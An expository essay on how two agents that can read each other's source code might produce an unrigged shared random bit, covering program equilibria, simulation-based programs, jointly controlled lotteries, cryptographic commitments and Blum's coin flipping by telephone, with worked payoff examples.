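# Fair coin flips between agents that can read each other's source code

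## Two agents that can read each other's code and need a coin flip

A coin flip settles a dispute fairly because neither party can predict or influence the result. Cryptographers and game theorists have long studied substitutes for the coin when the parties distrust each other or cannot meet. In an extreme version of the problem, both parties are programs that can read each other's source code and predict each other's surroundings well enough to know how any coin there would land. They still need one bit, a 0 or a 1, that both will act on and that nobody has rigged.

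Game theory models players who can read each other's code with program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the text of the other programs as input and then outputs a move. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, introduces the field and the stable outcomes, or equilibria, that such programs can reach. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that program games obey a folk theorem, which means, roughly, that any outcome giving every player at least what that player could secure alone can be an equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof very brittle and studies programs that work by running their opponents. It proves a folk theorem for these programs when they all share a source of randomness, then works out which equilibria exist without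 one. The folk theorem assumes the shared randomness and leaves open how two programs could get it.

In 2024, Mikhail Samin, who works on AI governance, asked on the forum LessWrong, "Can agents coordinate on randomness without outside sources?" His two agents want to cooperate by letting chance decide which of them gets something they cannot split, but neither has a source of randomness that the other cannot predict. He leaned towards "no". The schemes he could think of, such as a pact not to look at part of each other's code until the time comes, seemed to him to fail against somebody who had read one agent's code first and designed the other agent accordingly.

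The setting he had in mind was acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other, and who each keep their side because they can work out what the other would do. *Acausal Trade* connects the idea to the philosopher Gary Drescher, whose version requires identical or similar agents, so that each can guess the other's behaviour from its own. Acausal trade drops that requirement, and Samin's agents can differ to any degree.

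### The green sky and the purple sky

Samin illustrated the question with a scenario he called very unrealistic. Two unconnected agents simulate the same third world, and each knows that the other exists. The description of that world specifies everything except which type of particle will hit a certain planet in a thousand years. One type would turn the sky green and the other would turn it purple. The people on the planet do not care about the colour, but they care a great deal about staying connected to those they love, and they would hate for a version of those people to exist in a separate, disconnected world. If one agent chooses green and the other chooses purple, that happens, because one history becomes two.

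Both agents give weight to what the inhabitants want. The first also likes people to see more green, and the second likes them to see more purple. So both would much rather have chance pick a single colour for the two simulations than let the world split. But somebody may have read the first agent's code and then designed the second agent and its environment so that the first agent's colour-picking procedure yields purple. Samin wanted a procedure that nobody could exploit in this way.

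### What the agents can and cannot know

Call the green-loving agent A and the purple-loving agent B. Each has the other's complete program, memory and inputs, and can run them; in this sense the agents are transparent. A cannot keep a secret number from B, and B can check that A will really do what it proposes to do. (There is a wrinkle: if A runs B, and B runs A, the computation may never finish. A program that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019, and that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* generalises, gets round this by acting, with some small probability, without running its opponent at all, so that the chain of simulations breaks off sooner or later. That remedy already uses up some randomness.)

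Samin's agents learn about each other through very detailed simulations, and each can perfectly foresee parts of the other's environment. B's model of A includes a die on A's table or the electrical noise in A's circuits, as well as A's code.

The two agents exchange no messages, so each must calculate the bit itself, and their results must match. They must also interpret the bit the same way. If A reads a 1 as green and B reads it as purple, the world splits just as it would without the bit. Anyone who can choose the labels after learning the bit can in effect choose the colour.

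A cannot tell from B's code why B exists, whether anybody designed it, what the designer wanted, whether the designer wrote B before or after reading A, or which drafts the designer rejected. Suppose a designer who likes purple writes two versions of B, runs each against a copy of A, and keeps a version that yields purple if there is one. If each run is equivalent to an independent fair toss, the chance that at least one version yields purple is 3/4. Every line of the chosen version can be honest, so A may find nothing wrong with it however long it looks, even though the designer biased the result by choosing between versions.

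### Coins, beacons and seeds

Suppose A tosses a physical coin and proposes heads for green. This would work between two people in a room, but here B learns the result by predicting it, and can do so before agreeing to anything. B accepts if the coin will land tails, and otherwise holds out for a later toss or the opposite labels. B's designer, with the same foresight, could have built the right demand into B in advance and made it look like a harmless quirk.

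If A used a coin that B could not foresee, and the two had no channel between them, B would never learn the result and could not set its own sky to match. A coin that B could foresee would be open to abuse, so a coin on one side does not work for disconnected agents. If the agents share a world, A could toss an unforeseeable coin in full view of B, so the puzzle has to assume that no such coin is available.

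Giving each agent a private coin does not help either, because A and B would pick the same colour only half the time. *Dicey Games*, by Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, describes a starker case, in which a team of three plays against the Devil. All four call heads or tails at the same moment, and the team wins only if all four calls match. The team wins with probability 1/8 if its members use independent coins, and with probability 1/2 if they share one source of randomness, because they then always agree and need only match the Devil.

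People who need common randomness can sometimes build a source of it. Live Science's *Scientists Across the Globe Are Hunting for Pure Randomness* describes projects to set up public "beacons" of random numbers, some of which use quantum physics experiments. A beacon that both agents could read and neither could predict would solve the problem. Agents with no external randomness have no such beacon, and anything that looks random inside A's world is either inaccessible to B or already in B's model.

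A pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short starting value (the seed) into a long sequence that passes for random, lets the agents agree on a bit but doesn't settle who controls it. Once both agents have the seed, they can compute the same sequence. American Scientist's *Randomness as a Resource* remarks that nobody knows how to manufacture randomness; we can only mine it from nature or farm it from seeds gathered there. A generator is a way of farming it, so the agents still need a seed. If B's designer picked the seed, the designer could have tried the generator beforehand and chosen one that leads to purple. If A picked it, B has the same reason for suspicion. Settling who controls the seed, or who chose this generator over the hundreds of others, is no easier than settling who controls the bit.

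### What counts as a fair flip

The agents need a shared bit, a 0 or 1 that both compute identically and act on. Manipulation is any choice, by an agent or its designer, that makes the value it prefers more likely than one half. Everything in the model is predictable, and the bit has a definite value as soon as both programs and the procedure exist, so "likely" needs an interpretation. One interpretation is to imagine many pairs of agents using the same procedure, where half of the designers on B's side want purple and half want green. If purple turns up more often for the designers who want it, they can manipulate the procedure.

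Cryptographers distinguish between strong and weak fairness. In a strong coin flip, as long as one side follows the procedure, both values keep a probability of one half whatever the other side does. A weak coin flip assumes that everybody knows which value favours which side. Let 0 stand for green, A's colour, and 1 for purple, B's colour. The flip is fair in the weak sense if A's side cannot raise the probability of 0 above one half and B's side cannot raise the probability of 1 above one half. B's side may still be able to raise the probability of 0.

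A weak coin flip is enough for dividing a single prize or choosing the colour of a single sky. If B biased the bit towards green, it would only reduce its own chances of winning, and A would have no complaint. A also doesn't need to know what B's designer secretly wants, because the guarantee protects A against a designer who wants purple, and one who wants green would only help A. Strong flips matter when nobody can say in advance which outcome an agent will want to favour, for instance if the agents mean to reuse the bit for a later decision on which their preferences are still unclear.

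Attempts to build a fair coin flip often use XOR, which combines two bits into one, giving 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Changing either input changes the output. So if the two inputs are independent and one is a fair toss, the result is fair even if the other input is not. But an agent that sees the other's bit before choosing its own can dictate the result.

The other tool is a hash, a fixed public function that turns any text into a short string that looks random. SHA-256, a widely used hash, returns 256 bits however long the text is, and changing one letter of the text produces a string that looks unrelated. An agent that wants a single bit can take the first of the 256. A hash needs no seed or secret, so both agents can compute it and get the same answer, and so can a designer.

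### Whether the situation is possible at all

Some of Samin's readers doubted that he had described a coherent situation. One asked how A could know B's source code without communication or any causal link. The same reader wondered whether A and B were only proxies for two other agents, C and D, and if so, how A could be sure that D would not ignore B's decision. Another reader, discussing the two skies, argued that if A can simulate B and its environment but not D, then presumably D can no longer affect B or its environment, or the simulation would go wrong. That removes part of the worry, because D could have interfered only in the past, by choosing B's code and surroundings.

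One respondent thought the agents could in principle get their coin flip, but considered this kind of mutual checking useless in practice because at least one of the agents would be unable to carry out the check.

A different objection was that randomness might be the wrong thing to look for. One reader suspected that the agents would be more likely to match colours if they looked for a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people who cannot talk to each other coordinate by settling on such options. Looking for a focal point is good advice for getting a single sky, but it doesn't make the choice fair. If green stands out, A gets its way every time, and a designer who knows what stands out to A can exploit that too.

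Samin answered the question about proxies by narrowing the puzzle. He suggested taking A's position and assuming that A has no designer. A wants to coordinate with B without letting B exploit it, even if B has a parent that chose its code adversarially. Samin set aside whether A could reach an understanding with every possible parent. He also excluded partners that have no interest in coordinating and would always output the same colour.

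This reply clarifies the puzzle but doesn't explain how the agents read each other's code. That gap matters less than it may seem, because almost the same question arises in a program game, where the rules give each program the other's text and no one has to simulate distant worlds. A and B are the submitted programs, their designers are the players who submit them, and the programs need a coin flip. The difference is timing. Players in a program game usually submit simultaneously, so nobody can tailor a program to one already submitted. Samin allows B's designer to read A first, and A can't tell whether this happened. A scheme that is safe under simultaneous submission may be worthless in that case. A sceptical reader had already said that the critical missing information was whether either designer knew the other's design before starting work.

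## What a shared random bit is worth when one thing cannot be divided

How much the two agents lose without a shared bit depends on what happens when they fail to match. We can calculate the loss in two small games.

### Insist or yield

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two people who both want one precious thing that they cannot share, such as custody of a child. Each of them either insists or yields. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets it, and otherwise nobody does. With A and B in the two roles, and A's payoff first in each cell, the table is:

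| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A yields | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

An agent that yields to one that insists still gets a payoff of 2, which fits someone who would rather the other side get the thing than nobody. The example of the two skies fits the same table. A insists by choosing green and yields by choosing purple, B does the reverse, and the world splits whenever both insist or both yield.

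Suppose the agents share a fair random bit and agree that A insists if it is 0 and B insists if it is 1. Each agent's expected payoff is then (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Neither has a reason to break the agreement after seeing the bit, because if only one agent switches its move, they clash and that agent gets 0.

Without the shared bit, each agent has only a private coin. A insists with probability p and B with probability q, so A expects 3p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q and B expects 2p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q. These are equal only if p = q, and then each agent expects 5p(1 − p). The maximum is 1.25 each, at p = 1/2. This is half of what the shared bit gives, because half of the time they both insist or both yield. If they don't agree on a rate and each plays its best response to the other's mixing, they both insist with probability 3/5 and expect 1.2.

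In this game, an agent that always gives in gets 2, which is more than either agent gets when they use private coins to treat each other equally. B would therefore do better to let A have its green sky than to insist on that kind of fairness. The total is 5 whenever one of them gets the thing. A shared bit doesn't raise that total, but it lets the agents be fair without losing half of it.

### Fight or relinquish

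Kalai and colleagues also give a harsher game, in which losing pays nothing and a fight leaves both sides with a little:

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| A relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

A shared fair bit that decides who relinquishes gives each agent an expected payoff of 5. With private coins, if both fight with probability p, each expects 2p² + 10p(1 − p), or 10p − 8p². This is largest at p = 5/8, which gives each agent 3 1/8. Payoffs are again equal only when both agents fight at the same rate, so no pair of private coins gives both an equal payoff higher than this. At p = 5/8, both agents fight about 39 per cent of the time and both relinquish about 14 per cent of the time, so a single winner takes the prize less than half the time.

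The bit also needs enforcement here, because the loser of a coin toss would rather fight than relinquish. Fighting gives an agent 2 instead of 0 if the other agent fights, and 10 instead of 0 if the other relinquishes. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a mediator who privately recommends moves could not get the players payoffs better than (2, 2), because a player would ignore any advice to relinquish.

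Transparent agents have an advantage over people in this respect, because A can read in B's code whether B will obey the bit, and can refuse to obey it if B won't. But each agent must commit to the procedure before working out the bit. An agent that first finds out it has lost would get 0 by obeying and 2 by fighting, so it will fight.

The same payoffs determine how much rigging an agent might accept. A can guarantee itself 2 by fighting, so a lottery is at least as good as fighting if A's chance of winning is at least 1/5. Against the designer who chooses between two versions of B, A's chance falls to 1/4 and its expected payoff to 2.5, which is still better than fighting. With three versions, A's chance is 1/8 and its expected payoff is 1.25, so it should refuse. In insist-or-yield, A never has reason to refuse, since even a lottery it is certain to lose gives it 2. An agent that agrees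 to anything better than its fallback would accept these rigged lotteries, and a designer who has read its code will know how much rigging it will accept. To be protected from this, the agents need a bit that nobody can steer.

### The missing middle

The loss is easy to see on a graph of A's payoff against B's, where winning the single prize is worth 1 and not winning it is worth 0. If A always wins, the payoffs are (1, 0), and if B always wins, they are (0, 1). A shared lottery can reach any point on the straight line between these two, and a fair bit gives the midpoint, (1/2, 1/2).

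With private coins, the agents can reach only the ends of that line. Suppose A claims the prize with probability p, B claims it with probability q, and the prize is destroyed if both claim it. Then A expects p(1 − q) and B expects q(1 − p). The square roots of those two payoffs never add up to more than 1, so the best reachable points lie on a curve that bends towards the origin. If A claims four times in five and B once in five, the payoffs are 0.64 and 0.04, which sum to 0.68. If each claims half the time, the payoffs are 0.25 each and sum to 0.5. Along this curve, the agents waste more of the prize as they get closer to an even division. One fair shared bit lets them reach the midpoint of the line, and further bits let them reach other points, for example if they agree that A should win three times in four.

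The prize is wasted more often when there are more claimants. Istrate (2021), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, discusses the Platonia Dilemma, Douglas Hofstadter's puzzle in which each of n people may send their name to a referee, and a sender wins the prize only if nobody else sends a name. If each person sends a name with probability p, each wins with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the best choice is p = 1/n. With two people, each has a 1/4 chance, as above. With twenty, each has about a 1.9 per cent chance, compared with 5 per cent in a shared lottery, and nobody wins about 62 per cent of the time.

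Randomness that only some of the players share is worth more than none but less than randomness they all share, at least in the game against the Devil that Brice and colleagues describe. If every pair of teammates shares a die but no die is common to all three, the team can win with probability at most about 0.278. That is slightly more than the 1/4 it would get if just two of them shared a die, and well short of the 1/2 it would get with a common one. The team's dice are useful only if the Devil can't see them. A and B have no such opponent, so their bit can be public, provided that nobody chose it and nobody could use it while the terms were still open.

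### What programs gain by reading each other

Reading the other side's code solves the problem of enforcement almost completely. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both cooperate. A player who submits anything else meets defection and ends up worse off. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

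The folk theorem extends the trick to every game. Each player has a threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when they may randomize their moves and it responds as well as it can. In fight-or-relinquish the threat point is 2, because the other side can always fight. In insist-or-yield it is 1.2, which B can impose by insisting with probability 3/5. The players pick a target arrangement that gives each of them at least its threat point. They all submit the same program, which contains the target and a punishment for each player. When the program runs, it compares the submitted texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its player's part of the target. If one differs, it plays the punishment for the player who submitted that text.

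In fight-or-relinquish, each player could submit a program that fights with probability 5/8 if the other program's text matches its own, and otherwise always fights. If both players submit this program, each has an expected payoff of 3 1/8, and a player who submits a different program can't get more than 2.

But they cannot get 5 this way. Each of Tennenholtz's programs outputs probabilities for its own moves, and a separate random draw for each player then picks its move. A's program can read that B's will fight five times in eight, but it cannot tell from B's text whether B's will fight this time. The "feasible" payoffs in the theorem are those that such separate draws can produce, so the theorem covers the sagging curve and the points under it. Tennenholtz notes that he does not use a "convex hull" of programs, which would also contain the straight lines between points, and he leaves mixtures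 of programs for further study.

The players could still get a winner without a random draw. Tennenholtz gives each program an index, 1 or 2, so that two copies of the same text can act differently. In insist-or-yield, if both players submit a text that insists when its index is 1 and yields when its index is 2, the payoffs are (3, 2). But both players then want to be player 1, so they now disagree about who gets which index. Someone impartial could assign the indices by lot, but that would be the coin flip.

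Kalai and colleagues noticed that their commitment devices achieve more than Tennenholtz's programs, which play the same role, even though the devices may only output a definite move. In a variant of fight-or-relinquish with two ways of fighting, the best equal payoff in Tennenholtz's equilibria is again 3 1/8, while theirs reach 5. They explain that Tennenholtz's players each settle on one program for certain, while players in their model may pick devices at random, and two such random picks can be turned into a joint lottery. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, similarly has players choose at random among ordinary deterministic programs, and gets arbitrarily close to the payoffs that a joint lottery allows.

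Both repairs use randomness that the players have but their programs lack. A and B lack it too. The result of any coin their designers tossed before writing them is now in the code, where the other agent can read it.

More recent work mostly describes programs in one of these two ways. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a program returns a probability for each of its own moves, as Tennenholtz's programs do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which tests language models in program games, a program returns a single action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search for a proof of what the other will do and then make a definite move. It distinguishes pure program equilibria, in which each player submits one program, from mixed ones, in which players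 draw their programs from a distribution. In a pure equilibrium of programs like these, the outcome is a single cell of the payoff table. The only equal outcome in insist-or-yield is then (0, 0), and no equal outcome in fight-or-relinquish is better than the fight.

This fits Samin's agents better than the private-coin figures of 1.25 and 3 1/8, because those figures assume coins that the other side cannot foresee, and A and B lack even such coins.

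### Programs that run each other

Programs that compare each other's source text will punish each other over a single extra space, even if their writers had the same idea. The programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer first posted in December 2024, avoid this problem by running each other. The paper also gives the clearest account of what shared randomness adds.

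In the version with shared randomness, every program receives the other programs and the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The designer of the programs also fixes a small threshold, say 0.1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below the threshold. If the count is zero, it makes an opening move at once. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, so the count is two. The program first runs all the programs, including itself, on the list starting from 0.04, where each gets a count of zero and makes its opening move. It then runs them all on the list starting from 0.35, where each gets a count of one. It treats these two runs as the first two rounds of a repeated game and chooses its real move as though it were in round three.

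The count drops with every layer of simulation, so the process always ends. A program's input doesn't show whether the program is being simulated or playing the real game, because a list with its first entries missing looks like any other list. The program therefore can't behave well in the simulations and badly afterwards. A program might also try to avoid detection by using private random numbers, but the simulating program can see that it has read them and punish it.

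With this construction, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves the stronger folk theorem, which says that any payoffs a joint lottery can produce can arise in equilibrium if they give every player more than the threat point. In the proof, the list both synchronises the simulations and serves as the lottery. In fight-or-relinquish, A and B could agree that A fights and B relinquishes when the first number on the list falls in the lower half of its possible range, and the reverse otherwise, which gives each an expected payoff of 5.

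But the list is part of the game's definition and isn't produced by the programs. It arrives as an input after the players have submitted their programs, and none of them can influence it. An earlier construction by DiGiovanni and Clifton, which the paper compares with its own, also assumes a shared randomising device.

The second half of the paper replaces the shared list with a private one for each program. Its example is a game in which three pirates have plundered 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate may instead defect and try to run off with more than a fair share. Up to two defectors, chosen in numerical order, then get 14 each and drop the rest in the sea, and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate may also hire a lawyer. One lawyer has no effect against a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, the gold is split equally and each pirate gets 9 after fees.

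With the shared list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation. Pirates 2 and 3 get the same result when they simulate pirate 1, so they can hire their lawyers together, which limits a defector to 9.

With private lists, pirate 1 can cheat. Its program defects with probability 3/4, and it decides by looking at a number so far along the list that the number stays the same in every simulated round, so a program that simulates pirate 1 sees it defect in every round or in none. Pirates 2 and 3 use different lists, so each independently has a 1/4 chance of seeing no defections and cooperating. If they respond to defection by hiring lawyers, there is a 9/16 chance that both do so, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise it gets 14 if it actually defects and 10 if it doesn't, which averages 13. Its overall expected payoff is 10 3/4. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still collects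 14 in three cases out of four, because it is first in the numerical order. Including the little it gets in the fourth case, it expects 10 21/32. Pirate 1 gains by cheating whether the others hire lawyers, defect, or mix the two responses, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

More sophisticated simulations don't solve this problem. Any program of this type simulates to a depth that depends on its random numbers, and pirate 1 can choose to defect only when its depth is large. Another pirate can detect this only by simulating at least one layer deeper. For the punishment to deter pirate 1, pirate 2 must go one layer deeper than pirate 1's cut-off with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could use the same trick, so pirate 1 must go another layer deeper with probability at least 3/4, which is more than pirate 1's cut-off allowed for.

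The pirates wanted (10, 10, 10), which involves no chance, and needed shared random numbers only to punish in unison. In some games, private lists of random numbers are enough for that, for example when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. Even in those games, the programs can reach only outcomes that separate draws can produce. For A and B, this limit is more serious than the difficulty of punishing in unison, because it would remain even if each could enforce any agreement perfectly.

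### Doing without a lottery

People who must share one indivisible thing often manage without a coin. We can check whether their methods would also work for A and B, who face a single choice and have nothing to give each other.

The most common alternative is a side payment. In insist-or-yield, A could take the thing and pay B 0.5, leaving both with 2.5. In fight-or-relinquish, the winner would pay 5. Once the payment equalises the two positions, nobody has a motive to rig who wins. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) describes how players can arrange this without trusting each other. They commit to payments in steps, each small enough that the players can still punish anybody who stops early, and continue until nobody gains by deviating from the outcome they want.

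A payment requires something that both sides value and that one can give to the other, but A and B live in unconnected worlds. The nearest equivalent would be a payment in kind, in which A does something in its own world that B cares about. If there were a second question that mattered more to B than the colour of the sky, they could trade one for the other, but Samin's puzzle includes only the sky. Payments would also give B's designer another way to gain an advantage, by building a B that suffers terribly under green skies and demands compensation to match.

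Players who meet repeatedly can take turns. Kalai and colleagues mention this as the standard way to reach (5, 5) in repeated fight-or-relinquish, with each side threatening to resume fighting if the other skips its turn to relinquish. If the players care less about later rounds, whoever wins the first round has an advantage. At a discount of 10 per cent per round, the player who wins the odd-numbered rounds averages 5.26 and the other 4.74. This gap shrinks as the players become more patient. Agents that make a choice only once cannot take turns, because the one that relinquishes has no later round in which to win.

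With the shared list, the simulating programs can take turns inside the repeated game they simulate, with A winning when the count is even and B when it is odd. At a threshold of 0.1 the count is even about 53 per cent of the time, and a lower threshold brings that closer to half. Only the last round is real, and the shared list determines which round that is, so the turn-taking amounts to a coin flip. If A and B count along private lists, one may well get an even number while the other gets an odd one, and both then insist or both yield.

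If there are many copies of the disputed world, the agents can take half each. They could number the copies and make the even ones green and the odd ones purple, which needs no randomness and leaves nothing to rig as long as the copies are alike. This works only if the copies exist and each agent cares about the total over all of them. Samin's agents can't divide their two simulations this way, because a split is the outcome they want to avoid. Similarly, across the many pairs of agents that might be in this position, the rule could favour the A in half of the pairs and the B in the other half. That is some comfort to an A that cares how other As fare. An A that cares only about its own sky still faces a lottery, and will want to know who decided which half it landed in.

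Destroying part of the prize can also make the outcome equal. In insist-or-yield, the winner could throw away 1 of its 3, so that both agents have 2. That is less than the 2.5 they would expect from a fair lottery but more than they can get with private coins, and again it removes any motive to fix who wins. The pirates can do something similar by hiring lawyers, who take 3 of the 30 gold pieces and leave each pirate with 9. If all three hire a lawyer, no pirate can gain by doing anything else, so they can settle on this without shared random numbers, at a cost of one gold piece each. This method works only if the winner can give up part of the prize. In fight-or-relinquish the prize is all or nothing, so the winner would have to burn all 10 to be level with the loser, and the agents would be better off fighting.

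That leaves bargaining theory, the study of how to pick a reasonable agreement from the possible ones. John Nash's rule is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without one. The usual version assumes that the set of possible payoffs has no dents, which lotteries guarantee, but the rule can also be applied to a dented set. In insist-or-yield, with (0, 0) as the result of failing to agree, the product is 6 whether A or B wins, about 1.6 for private coins at equal rates, and 6.25 for the fair lottery. Without the lottery, the rule therefore produces a tie between A winning and B winning. Maximising the smaller of the two payoffs produces the same tie, at 2.

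In fight-or-relinquish, with the fight as the fallback, Nash's rule selects a single agreement if the agents have private coins: the equal one, which gives each agent 3 1/8. Without coins, no cell of the table is better than the fight for both agents, so they fight. In insist-or-yield, they can work out that one of them should yield, but the rule treats them alike and so doesn't determine which.

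## Sealed choices: commit-and-reveal and the jointly controlled lottery

Two agents who cannot work out which of them should yield could still draw lots if neither could rig the draw. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found a way to do this in the 1960s. The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was then funding their research with Richard Stearns on arms-control negotiations. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* collects the papers.

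Game theorists call the method a jointly controlled lottery. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) defines it as a public randomising device that the players generate themselves. Renault (2018), in a survey also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes the simplest case, in which two players must choose between one arrangement that the first prefers and another that the second prefers. Each picks one of two moves at random, and they reveal their moves at the same moment. With the two skies as the arrangements, the rule is:

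| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A plays 0 | green | purple |
| A plays 1 | purple | green |

The shared bit is the XOR of the two moves, with 0 for green and 1 for purple. To see why A can trust it, let X be A's bit, which is a fair toss, and let Y be B's bit, which is independent of X and equals 1 with some probability q. Then:

P(X XOR Y = 1) = P(X = 1)(1 − q) + P(X = 0)q
= ½(1 − q) + ½q = ½.

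B's probability q drops out, so B can play 1 always, never or half the time without changing the odds. Likewise, A can't change the odds if B's bit is a fair toss. But the first line is valid only if Y is independent of X. If B always plays the opposite of A's bit, Y on its own is also a fair toss, but the sky is always purple. If B can guess A's bit correctly with probability g, it can make the sky purple with probability g.

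The coins do not have to be fair as long as their bias is known. Suppose A's coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. With XOR, B could fix its own bit and get its favourite colour with probability 0.6. Solan, Solan and Solan (2018), in *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins*, solve this by having the players toss many times and keep a score. If both coins land heads 60 per cent of the time, the score goes down by 0.16 when both show heads and by 0.36 when both show tails, and up by 0.24 when they differ. If A tosses honestly and B shows heads, the expected change is 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0. If B shows tails, it is 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × (−0.36) = 0. B therefore can't push the score up or down on average, even if it sees all of A's earlier tosses before each move. The players stop when the sum of the squared changes reaches a preset limit, and the sign of the score gives the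 bit. Solan and colleagues prove that a high enough limit brings the probability of each result as close to one half as the players like.

Kalai and colleagues use numbers between 0 and 1 instead of bits. Each side submits one, and the fractional part of the sum selects the outcome. If A submits 0.83 and B submits 0.41, the sum is 1.24 and the fractional part is 0.24. On a dial marked from 0 to 1, A's number is a random position and B's number moves that position around the dial. Moving a uniformly random position this way leaves it uniformly random, so B gains nothing by choosing its number carefully. The players can divide the dial however they like. A boundary at 0.5 makes the lottery even, and one at 0.75 would let A win three times in four.

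Their commitment devices use this method to get each player the 5 that Tennenholtz's programs cannot reach. Each device contains a target lottery, a number for the dial, and a fallback move. If both devices name the same target, the dial determines the outcome. If they name different targets, each plays its fallback move, which its player draws at random so as to hold the other player to its threat point. So neither player can gain by changing its target or its number.

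### Envelopes and prime numbers

In all these lotteries, each side must choose before seeing the other's choice. The sides can ensure this by acting at exactly the same moment or by sealing their choices. For the insist-or-yield game, Kalai and colleagues propose a contract under which each player hands in a sealed envelope containing the integer 1 or 2. If the integers match, the first player insists and the second yields. If they differ, the players swap roles.

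Suppose B's envelope contains a 1. If A's also contains a 1, A gets the thing and a payoff of 3; if it contains a 2, A yields and gets 2. A player who picks either integer with equal probability therefore expects 2.5, and the same is true if B's envelope contains a 2. The contract protects only players who randomise. If B knows that A will pick 1, B can put a 2 in its own envelope and win every time.

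A footnote in the same paper replaces the envelopes with arithmetic. Each player openly submits a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract compares the number of factors. For example, 1,001 has three prime factors (7 × 11 × 13) and 1,003 has two (17 × 59). Numbers this small are easy to factor, but if the primes have hundreds of digits, no known method lets anyone else find them in a reasonable time. To reveal the choice, the player names the primes, and anyone can multiply them together and test that each is prime.

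Cryptographers call a locked value like this a commitment. A commitment must be hiding, meaning the other side cannot learn the value before its author opens it, and binding, meaning the author cannot open it to a different value. A postcard binds its author but hides nothing, while an envelope that its author keeps in a drawer hides the value but lets the author swap the contents. The product of primes is perfectly binding, because an integer has only one factorisation into primes, but it hides the value only to the extent that factoring the product is hard.

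Submitting the integers openly creates a loophole if one player can wait for the other. The first player wins when the numbers of factors match, so it could submit a copy of the second player's integer. It couldn't open the copy by itself, but it could wait for the second player to name the primes and then repeat them. The contract can block this crude version of the attack by rejecting duplicates.

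### A coin flip by telephone

The classic commit-and-reveal protocol comes from *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981). In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to flip a coin by phone to decide who gets the car. Bob can't see the coin, so he doesn't want to call heads and then hear Alice report tails.

In the simplest version, Alice and Bob first agree on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Alice picks a whole number, applies the function and sends Bob the result as her commitment. Bob replies by guessing whether her number is even or odd. Alice then opens the commitment by sending him the number. Bob checks it by applying the function and comparing the result with her commitment. He wins if he guessed right.

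The function must give no hint of whether the number is odd, and Blum warned that functions this secure might be hard to find or might not exist. His full protocol needs only a weaker assumption, that factoring large numbers is hard.

Bob picks two secret primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice their product n. The paper specifies 80-digit primes, but this example uses 7 and 11, so n is 77. Alice picks a number at random, say 10, squares it and sends Bob the remainder after division by 77, which is 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Each has a sign, called its Jacobi symbol, which anybody can calculate quickly without knowing the factors of n. The sign is +1 for 10 and 67, and −1 for 32 and 45.

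Bob replies with a guess at the sign of Alice's number. Alice sends him the 10. He squares it, confirms that the remainder is 23, and works out the sign to see whether he guessed right.

Bob knows the factors of n, so he can find all four candidates. But two have each sign, and Alice was equally likely to have started from any of the four, so even unlimited computing power would not improve his guess. Alice could try to cheat by claiming, after she hears his guess, that her number was 32 instead of 10. But the difference between 32 and 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Either candidate of the opposite sign would let her find a factor of n in this way, so finding one is as hard as factoring n, which Alice cannot do if n has 160 digits.

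Blum's commitment hides the value perfectly but is binding only if factoring is hard. Committing with a product of primes does the reverse, binding perfectly but hiding the value only if factoring is hard. No exchange of ordinary messages can be perfect in both respects. If a commitment hides its value even from someone with unlimited computing power, then it can be opened either way, and a committer with unlimited computing power could find both openings.

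Bob could also cheat by choosing primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. All four candidates would then have the same sign, and Bob could calculate it. To rule this out, Alice checks that n itself leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, then has Bob send her 80 squares. She replies with a random sign for each, and Bob must produce a root of each square with the sign she chose. With a rigged n, he would have a one in two chance of succeeding on each square and about a one in 10²⁴ chance of passing the whole test.

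Alice needs random numbers for both this test and her commitment. Blum assumes that each side has its own true random number generator.

### Refusing to open

Alice learns the result as soon as she hears Bob's guess, while Bob has to wait for her to open the commitment. If she has lost, she can hang up instead of opening it. To deal with this, Blum had the parties sign their messages, so that either could go to a judge who would force the other to finish. The judge's rules are simple enough for a computer to follow.

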